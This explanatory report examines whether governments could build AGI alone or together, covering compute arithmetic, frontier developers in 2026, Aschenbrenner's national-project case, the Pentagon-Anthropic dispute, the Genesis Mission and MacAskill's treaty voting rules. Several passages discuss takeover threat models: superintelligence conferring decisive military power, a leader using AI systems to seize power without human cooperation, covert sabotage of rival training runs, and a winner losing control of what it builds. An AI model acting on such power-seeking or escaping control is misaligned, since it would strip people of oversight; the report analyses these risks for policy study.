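# Whether governments could build AGI, alone or together, and how they would divide the work and the benefits

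## What a government-led AGI project would be, and who builds frontier AI now

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Private companies, most of them American, have come closest to it. They build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some researchers would like governments to take over this work or set up a rival effort, alone or together. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though Cassel writes in *Sam Altman wonders* that Altman may not think it likely.

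In this report, a project to build frontier AI is government-led if one or more governments fund and direct it, even when companies do the work.

### Where the bar for AGI sits

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system that matched the best tax lawyers but cost more to run than they charge would not qualify, nor would one that matched only the average lawyer. Read literally, the definition also covers manual work, so it requires robots.

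Tech Policy Press' *Charting a New Course*, an essay in favour of government-led development, defines AGI only as the ability to perform nearly any intellectual task that a human can do, leaving out cost and manual work. Companies sometimes use the term even more loosely. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The following month, the research institute Epoch AI described a test of whether six models could automate its work, using 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. Eleven tasks at one small institute are limited evidence, but they were desk work, where current systems should do best.

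How demanding the definition of AGI is would matter in practice, because a treaty to build AGI has to specify what counts as reaching it. Forethought's draft sets up an interim arrangement, and members must agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. Under OpenAI's usage, the five years would arguably have started in September 2026. Below, AGI means the ability to do essentially all economically useful work, regardless of cost, unless an author defines it differently.

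### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first install thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) in a data centre and connect them into a cluster that operates as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the other ingredients as data, algorithms and the skilled people who combine them. It describes computing power as the easiest ingredient for a government to control, because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

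Pre-training comes next. Engineers settle the model's design, then train it on an enormous amount of text and other data, much of it from the internet. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of text. The software compares that prediction with the actual fragment and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its next prediction. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

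After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which involves giving the model problems, scoring its answers, and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sastry and colleagues listed reinforcement learning in 2024 among the "enhancements" that follow the main training. It has become a much bigger part of the work since late 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering.

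The company then tests the model for ability and for danger, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. After testing, the company runs many copies of the model for its users, a stage called inference. Inference also takes a great many chips, though perhaps not most of them. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power for inference. The rest goes to experiments, abandoned attempts and the final training run, so a government that budgeted only for the final run would have too little computing power for the whole project.

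Some arithmetic on an invented model gives a feel for the units. Suppose it has one trillion weights, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment:

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

One such operation is a FLOP. Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip performs up to 35 quadrillion of them per second in dense workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, or about 1.26 × 10²⁰ in an hour. One chip running for one hour is a GPU-hour, so the run needs about 714,000 GPU-hours at full speed. Real clusters fall well short of full speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent the figure is about 1.8 million GPU-hours, and 10,000 chips would finish in a little over a week. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT manages 2 quadrillion operations per second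 at best, and 10,000 of those would take more than four months. (Both figures are peak speeds for coarse arithmetic. A real run would mix in slower, more exact calculation.)

Training produces a surprisingly small file. At one byte per weight, the hypothetical model would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and four or five R200 chips could hold it in memory. Anyone with the file and a few suitable machines can run the model without repeating the training. Partners in a joint project would therefore care a good deal about who keeps the weights.

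### From customer to owner

Governments can involve themselves in this process to very different degrees, and it helps to ask who pays and who directs the work. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that "nationalization", the word people often use, can obscure as much as it clarifies.

A government that only buys AI services can insist on terms in its contracts, but its main leverage is that it can buy from someone else. A subsidy, whether a grant, a tax break or free computing time, lowers the developer's costs and leaves most decisions with the developer. In the United States, some support currently goes from companies to the government. The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science, was to receive more than $1 billion from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD, compared with an expected $100 million of new federal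 money, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. A month later, Townhall put the developers' commitment at $2.4 billion of computing power.

In a public-private partnership, governments and companies share costs and control under a contract. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, member governments would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to carry them out.

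Compulsory direction leaves a company in private hands but removes its freedom to refuse the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how this might work in American law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel firms to accept contracts that national defence requires. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president who used both powers might reserve so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether the courts would accept such a broad use of the Act. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI in early 2026, officials suggested invoking the Act to make the company accept the government's contract terms. Cassel, relaying *Fortune*'s AI editor, describes the episode as a kind of "soft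 nationalization".

Even a government that owns part of a company does not necessarily direct it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto some corporate decisions. The golden share may well give Washington more say than the Intel stake, which is worth tens of billions of dollars.

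Here, "project" means an arrangement in which governments both pay for the work and decide what it is for. This includes partnerships in which the government sets the goals, compulsory direction accompanied by public money, and full takeovers after which the state runs the laboratory. It excludes purchases, subsidies, minority stakes and regulation. Forethought uses a slightly looser definition, in which an "international AGI project" is one that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee. A scheme that governments paid for and supervised, but in which a company's board chose what to train, might meet Forethought's definition but would not meet the one used here.

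### Who builds frontier AI at the end of 2026

None of the leading models comes from a government-led project in this sense. The three big American developers all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which was compiled from the vendors' own pages. It is unclear whether Meta belongs in this group. Tom's Hardware places it ahead of every Chinese developer, while Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States.

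The ranking of the top models depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 ranked first in late November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 65. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that it leads only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, but that was before GPT-6.2 came out.

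All of them become outdated quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November and 44 over the year. Governments that spent a year negotiating a joint project would have to aim well beyond the leading models at the start of the talks.

In China, too, companies build the leading models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides these companies into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Tom's Hardware adds Moonshot and Xiaomi. The best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind the best American ones, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven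 months. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could grow to nine months if American firms block distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

Most of these Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, whereas every American flagship on TecAdmin's November list is closed. A government with enough chips can therefore already run a model some months behind the frontier without training one. To be justified, a public project would have to offer either a frontier model or some control over what happens at the frontier.

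According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage over China at roughly 16 to 1, more than double what those shares imply. The estimates may differ because one is based on where the chips are and the other on who owns them. Either way, a group of countries without the United States would start with a small share of the world's AI computing power.

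Governments own little of the companies developing frontier AI. The US government had made 43 deals for stakes in companies by October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, but most were in chips, raw materials and quantum computing. OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to a July article, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The examples CBS News listed in late November include neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer, and a stake in Nvidia was still only an idea of President Trump's. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm, joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Investing in a round that large gives MGX a financial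 return, but hardly the right to decide what Anthropic trains.

Governments give AI companies as little direction as money. According to The National, the agreement that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 encourages them to install internal controls, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent oversight committee. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that Trump set up in October, drafts recommendations and is considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. It does not build AI. A commentary in Mint draws a sharp contrast with the Manhattan Project, which the US government started and ran. Beijing's influence over Chinese laboratories is harder to judge from outside, but the "rotating cast of dozens" that Gul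 describes looks much more like a competitive industry than a single state programme.

### Five views on who should build it

The simplest proposal for changing this arrangement is for one nation, most plausibly the United States, to build AGI itself. Others would have the United States lead a project with its allies. Forethought's plan, for example, would give the United States a majority of the votes on most questions. A worldwide project, perhaps under the United Nations, would also let China and countries with no AI industry join.

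Middle powers, meaning states or blocs other than the United States and China with economic or technical weight, could also pool their resources and pursue AGI without the United States. Forethought mentions such an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, though mainly as a threat that other democracies could use in bargaining with the Americans.

The opposing view to all four is that companies should continue to be the ones building AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a detailed version in which one or more corporations develop AGI under a government's rules, and investors around the world can buy their shares.

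## The case for one nation building it alone

The United States is the obvious candidate to build AGI alone, since it has the leading developers and most of the chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that Washington would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He meant this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks such a project is the least bad option.

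### Why a government, and why only one

Aschenbrenner expects millions of AGIs to take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year, which would lead to superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. A state that controlled superintelligence could invent new weapons, break into an enemy's computers and perhaps destroy its nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. That state's economy would also grow explosively. He thinks the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

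If so, AI companies would be guarding something far more valuable than a trade secret. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the finished product. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He wants the government to vet and monitor the researchers, move them to a secure site and protect the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on a year's research into how to secure a national project, goes further and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Outsiders have no good way to check that, but the case for a national project depends only on the weaker claim that a determined state could get in, which is easier to believe.

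State protection has limits too. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had army engineers, military police and counterintelligence units to build and guard its secret cities. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this as a model for AI. But Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design.

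There is also the matter of who gives the orders. If superintelligence is a weapon, its developer's chief executive would hold the kind of military power that democracies reserve for elected governments. Aschenbrenner thinks such a person could plausibly overthrow the government. Some AI companies have tried to restrain their executives with unusual boards, but he points out that these arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.)

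The last step concerns money and speed. Aschenbrenner imagines Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power, much as it found trillions within weeks when covid arrived in 2020. This part of the argument has held up least well, because companies have so far found the money themselves. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis in which AI-related spending accounted for about 38 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, though some economists dispute the figure. But a government could make competitors pool their chips, which investors can't do. Three developers of equal size could together carry out a training run three times as large as any of them could alone.

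Governments can be slow too. Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 from the American authorities, and that his colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the bomb project by at least a year. The full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

A country might build AGI without partners because each partner is another government to consult and another place from which secrets can leak. Aschenbrenner doesn't go that far. He would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies under American leadership. His essay therefore makes a strong case for a state project run from Washington, but a weaker one for excluding all other countries.

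### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made AGI the subject of the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. According to MeriTalk, the Commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the Pentagon to help give the program priority. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition sets a higher bar for mental work than most do, and it leaves out manual work.

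The commissioners had in mind government contracts with private companies, rather than the government laboratory in the desert that the name suggests. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Aschenbrenner also expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Such a programme would be government-led only if the contracts let the government decide what the companies trained.

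Some critics disagreed with the recommendation's premise, while others objected only to the Manhattan Project as a model. A journalist in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that the United States should lead in AGI, but thought the Apollo moon programme was a better precedent because it involved the whole of society, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single narrow aim. Two years on, the US government has no AGI programme of either kind.

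### Nationalisation in 2026

The American government came closest to commandeering an AI company in February 2026, over a much narrower issue. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of its Claude models. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would require other Pentagon suppliers to certify that they did not use Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the military's needs. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of weapons that fire without human involvement.

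It was doubtful that the Act stretched so far. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips) that no government had ever used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. A company can also object to an order for a product it does not already make. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought that the answer depended on exactly what the Pentagon demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that turning the Act on American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that support would matter for a national AGI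 project, which might well depend on the Act.

The week ended without a legal test. The government apparently cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). A defence official had told Axios that the Pentagon was still negotiating only because "we need them and we need them now". Supporters of a national project can fairly cite the episode as proof that a company may withhold an important military technology from an elected government.

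The next evening Altman took questions on the social network X, where he said a government project might be better. He added that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. Nor did he want it to happen to a competitor. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government's treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent". One user asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, answered that they would not, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys, according to a summary on the discussion site SoylentNews. The partnership Altman prefers would therefore leave the final say with a chief executive, which is the arrangement Aschenbrenner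 most wants to end.

Other calls for public ownership come from the left and have little to do with beating China. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on certain AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take the companies away from "oligarchs" who endanger jobs, freedom and perhaps lives. When readers mistook this for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. But none of the powers Grantham-Philips describes in the Act transfers ownership, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property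 it takes.

Of these proposals, Sanders's could produce a government-led project, because half the votes would give the government much of the control over a company. The smaller stakes now under discussion would not produce one. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun through stakes, subsidies, export controls and vetoes, but a government can use all of these without deciding what anyone trains. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees these measures as part of the demand for central control that every major communications technology eventually attracts.

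### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that sounds most like a national AGI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that compares it "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's large collection of scientific data. Scientists are to use it to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

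The order does not mention AGI. Its priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. Its first big deadline gave the Department of Energy 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge. The overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2026). A project could reach that goal without building AGI.

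The Genesis Mission's funding is also on the scale of a science programme. The first awards, in December 2025, totalled $320 million and went largely to national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years if future budgets allow, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The money would fund more computing infrastructure and eleven joint research teams in fields such as fusion, quantum information and particle physics. The $1 billion total is less than a sixtieth of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in one funding round.

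By July 2026 companies and other partners had promised the Genesis Mission support worth more than $800 million, including computing time and access to their models, according to the Department of Energy. The mission therefore uses frontier AI that others build. According to CAFE, the government owned the bomb that the Manhattan Project produced, whereas Genesis is building a platform with private partners on commercial terms still to be settled. A future president might use the platform and its security rules for a different purpose, but would first need far more chips and money.

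### China's approach

The case for an American project would be stronger if China had one. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state instead provides direction and finance while private developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete. Kalash describes China as treating AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project, and The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits Beijing with investing in talent and steady research funding. The Communist Party expects to hold shares in such companies, according to Daily Maverick. In 2021, for example, a state-backed entity took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a board seat. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services.

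China could still have a secret government AGI laboratory. The Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the American vice president. But China is short of AI computing power, and a hidden project of frontier size would probably have to take chips from the companies that now produce China's best models. If the American government started an AGI project to beat a Chinese one, present evidence suggests it would be the first of the two governments to do so.

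### Sabotage and racing

Beijing might respond by starting its own project or by attacking the American one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes the second possibility. A state that expected a rival to gain decisive power would have strong reason to act before that happened. It could begin by spying, then damage training runs with covert cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres, which are large and hard to hide. A national project that openly aimed at dominance would invite such attacks. The paper argues that fear of them could deter every great power from a bid for dominance, and calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

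Defenders of a state project can reply that if China would bomb a government's cluster to prevent superintelligence, it would have the same reason to bomb OpenAI's. Aschenbrenner expects a government to protect the site better, and an attacker would also risk war with the United States. This reply is sound but incomplete, because a state project would still put more of the work in fewer places, and rivals would have less doubt about its military purpose. Private plans can sound alarming too: in October 2026 Altman described to his staff an endgame in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

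In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence. They assume for the sake of argument that it would bring decisive power, but say this undermines the case for a race. The more power there is to win, the more likely a losing state is to go to war over it. Haste also raises the risk that the winner cannot control what it has built. They think both states would do better to hold back, if each could be confident that the other was doing so too.

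Aschenbrenner answers that American companies are already racing one another, and that merging them would end that race and create a lead, part of which the government could use for safety. He gives the example of delaying a training run by three months because test results look ambiguous. With China six or seven months behind, one such delay would use up about half the lead. A second would leave almost none of it, unless the project had pulled further ahead or the two governments had agreed to slow down together.

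The original Manhattan Project is also a warning that such projects can be hard to stop. Its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. According to Common Dreams, that threat had largely gone by the time the project was well under way, but the work continued and wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent.

### How far the bomb analogy holds

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is leading to misguided AI policy. She points out that a nuclear launch kills directly, within half an hour, while much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misused models that companies had released. A secret national laboratory would do nothing by itself to stop people from misusing models already on sale, or those whose weights Chinese companies publish.

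AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI is valuable by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Even a crude bomb changes how other states treat the country that has it. A rival that finished building AGI six months later might have most of the same abilities, in which case being first would be worth much less than it was with the atomic bomb in 1945.

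This turns on how fast AI improves. Suppose that ability, on some measure, doubles every six months. A rival six months behind is then half as capable. Now suppose that automated research cuts the doubling time to one month. The same delay puts the rival behind by a factor of

2⁶ = 64

The figures are invented, but they show why Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his forecast of explosive progress. If that forecast is right, a short lead could be decisive, even though AI differs from the bomb in almost every other way. The military argument for a national project is much weaker if progress stays near its current pace, though the worry about theft remains.

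### One government in control

A successful project would give one government, and perhaps one person, enormous power over its own citizens and other countries. Aschenbrenner thinks this is still safer than trusting the chief executives of AI companies, because courts, elections and a military that refuses illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, and no company has anything comparable. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

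Those restraints may fail for a reason he gives himself when discussing companies. He notes that a chief executive who seized power would not need the cooperation of employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not need human cooperation either. The nuclear chain of command is not very reassuring. As Gibbons explains, the American president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that.

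The Anthropic dispute is a small example of the check on government that could be lost. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own terms. In a national project, that refusal would have to come from an official the president could dismiss, or from Congress or a court, which might not learn of the plan in time. Congress could write limits into the law that funded the project, but a government that controlled superintelligence might ignore them. Aschenbrenner's own solution includes bringing in allied democracies, which he expects to provide "helpful checks and balances".

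## The case for a joint project that includes the United States

The philosopher William MacAskill wants allies in an American project mainly to restrain the government that leads it, though they could also bring money, chips and researchers. He fears that a country in control of AGI could slide into dictatorship. In a coalition, each country would fear domination by the others, so it would insist on checks before joining. A single democracy might elect a leader with dictatorial ambitions, but most of a coalition's leaders would be very unlikely to have them at the same time.

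MacAskill also wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while. With no competitor close behind, it could slow down for a few months when its systems began to improve quickly, and refuse to allow the most dangerous uses. Forethought published his plan in January 2026 under the name "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project would have most of its benefits even if other countries had real influence over only a few decisions and the United States ran everything else.

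### Nine founding members

The United States would found the project with eight other countries. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they already have ways of sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he chose a small group because it can agree quickly. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that the plan may be the best feasible option if the United States would not accept less influence than it gets under the plan.

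MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some international organisations, perhaps at a discount if it supplied chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out risks offending the supplier the project most needs, and China may well refuse to join anyway.

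Members would promise not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty implements this promise by requiring members to get the organisation's approval for any training run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They must also let the organisation verify that the run does not give the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The organisation can move the threshold as algorithms improve. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would take about twelve weeks to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors would have to keep track of every cluster of roughly that size.

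States that stay out of the project can remain "in good standing" if they respect the same limit and do not attack members. They could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, while those that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade. The incentive to comply could be strong if AGI transformed the world economy, but it would be much weaker for a state that expected to build AGI itself.

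The project would own the models its hired developers produced. MacAskill accepts that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would "gladly trade" the lost time for developers who could stop and start as they judged best, because he expects far more labour to be available for safety work once AI systems can do some of it.

### What the votes would allow

Votes in the organisation would be based on share ownership. At Intelsat, they were based on how much each member used the satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States would own 52 percent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

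Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the treaty's accompanying notes, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Under the treaty, major decisions include choosing the developer, limiting the goals a model may have, deploying a model, releasing weights, excluding a would-be member and changing the treaty.

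The list does not include starting a training run. Two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a general safety policy for the project, but within that policy the United States could decide when and how much to train. The treaty also leaves open whether "deploy" covers using a model inside the project. If Aschenbrenner is right that AGIs will take over AI research, the decision to have them develop their successors could be the most important of all, and allies would want a say in it.

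There is a bigger problem with the two-thirds rule, which concerns the shares that carry no votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 percent, and the organisation counted only the votes that members could actually cast. The American share would then be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent

This is just over two-thirds. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing would carry votes, since many of those countries would not be members. The American share of the votes under each reading would be:

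| Who buys the 23 percent | If the reserved 10 percent votes | If it does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

To bring the United States below two-thirds, countries would have to buy slightly more than one of the 23 percentage points on the first reading and more than eleven on the second.

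If the American share did pass two-thirds, the founders' rule would be the only remaining check. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it, such as the four chip-making countries or the four Five Eyes partners. But the draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could choose the developer, release a model and rewrite the treaty without any other country's consent.

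This is probably an oversight in a plan that Forethought presents as work in progress. Negotiators could repair it by putting the founders' rule into the treaty, or by measuring two-thirds against all shares rather than votes. The repaired plan would let allies block major decisions. They still could not start anything themselves, because no majority is possible without the United States, and they could order a pause in training only if the safety policy already required one. Countries outside the founding group would have even less power, because the nine founders together would hold 67 percent of the shares, enough to outvote the rest of the world on any question.

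### Why Washington might agree

MacAskill thinks the United States would gain enough to accept these limits. Other members would share the cost and send researchers, who might otherwise hesitate to help build a technology that left their own countries powerless. Some of the best American researchers might also prefer an international project to a national one, and accept its security rules more readily. The most valuable gain may be a secure supply of chips. Members could give the project priority for chips, and encourage TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, to expand.

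Other democracies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill would like them to form a bloc before they approach Washington, which would give them more bargaining power. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

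Some of these pressures look weak now. Investors are paying for frontier AI, so the United States does not yet need money from other governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, and doubts that they could replace that protection. Japan or South Korea would therefore take a large risk by cutting off American chip companies. The Netherlands is in a stronger position, though it too depends on an American-led alliance.

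The case for a joint project depends largely on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing costs would be one of the better arguments for the plan. If they expect AI to become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, they would give up far more for a safe lead, and frightened allies might make much more extreme threats. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely.

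He has also become less sure that the project is a good idea. In a footnote, he says that since first writing the plan, he has come to think it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will be fairly modest, and that companies will solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because a few months' pause is worth less if progress is gradual, and governments have less reason to take over the work if companies make their systems safe anyway.

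### An allied partnership without votes

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the main AI companies in which the allies would have no votes. He thinks that consensus, one vote per country and voting weighted by contributions could each lead to deadlock or leave the United States in the minority. The American government would instead notify and consult its partners, then decide. Partners could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and leave if the United States ignored them.

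Belfield takes the F-35 fighter programme as his model. Lockheed Martin leads the work, with subcontractors from participating countries. Partner countries are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get the aircraft. The United States has first access. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending, which would be a serious problem for a project that had to keep up with companies releasing new models every few months.

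The partnership's members would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance, building one cluster and training one frontier model. If that went well, they would buy the following generation, and every year or two they could decide again whether to continue. Private and national projects could join later. Proceeding in stages would avoid the enormous commitment that MacAskill's treaty would require before any government knew whether the arrangement worked.

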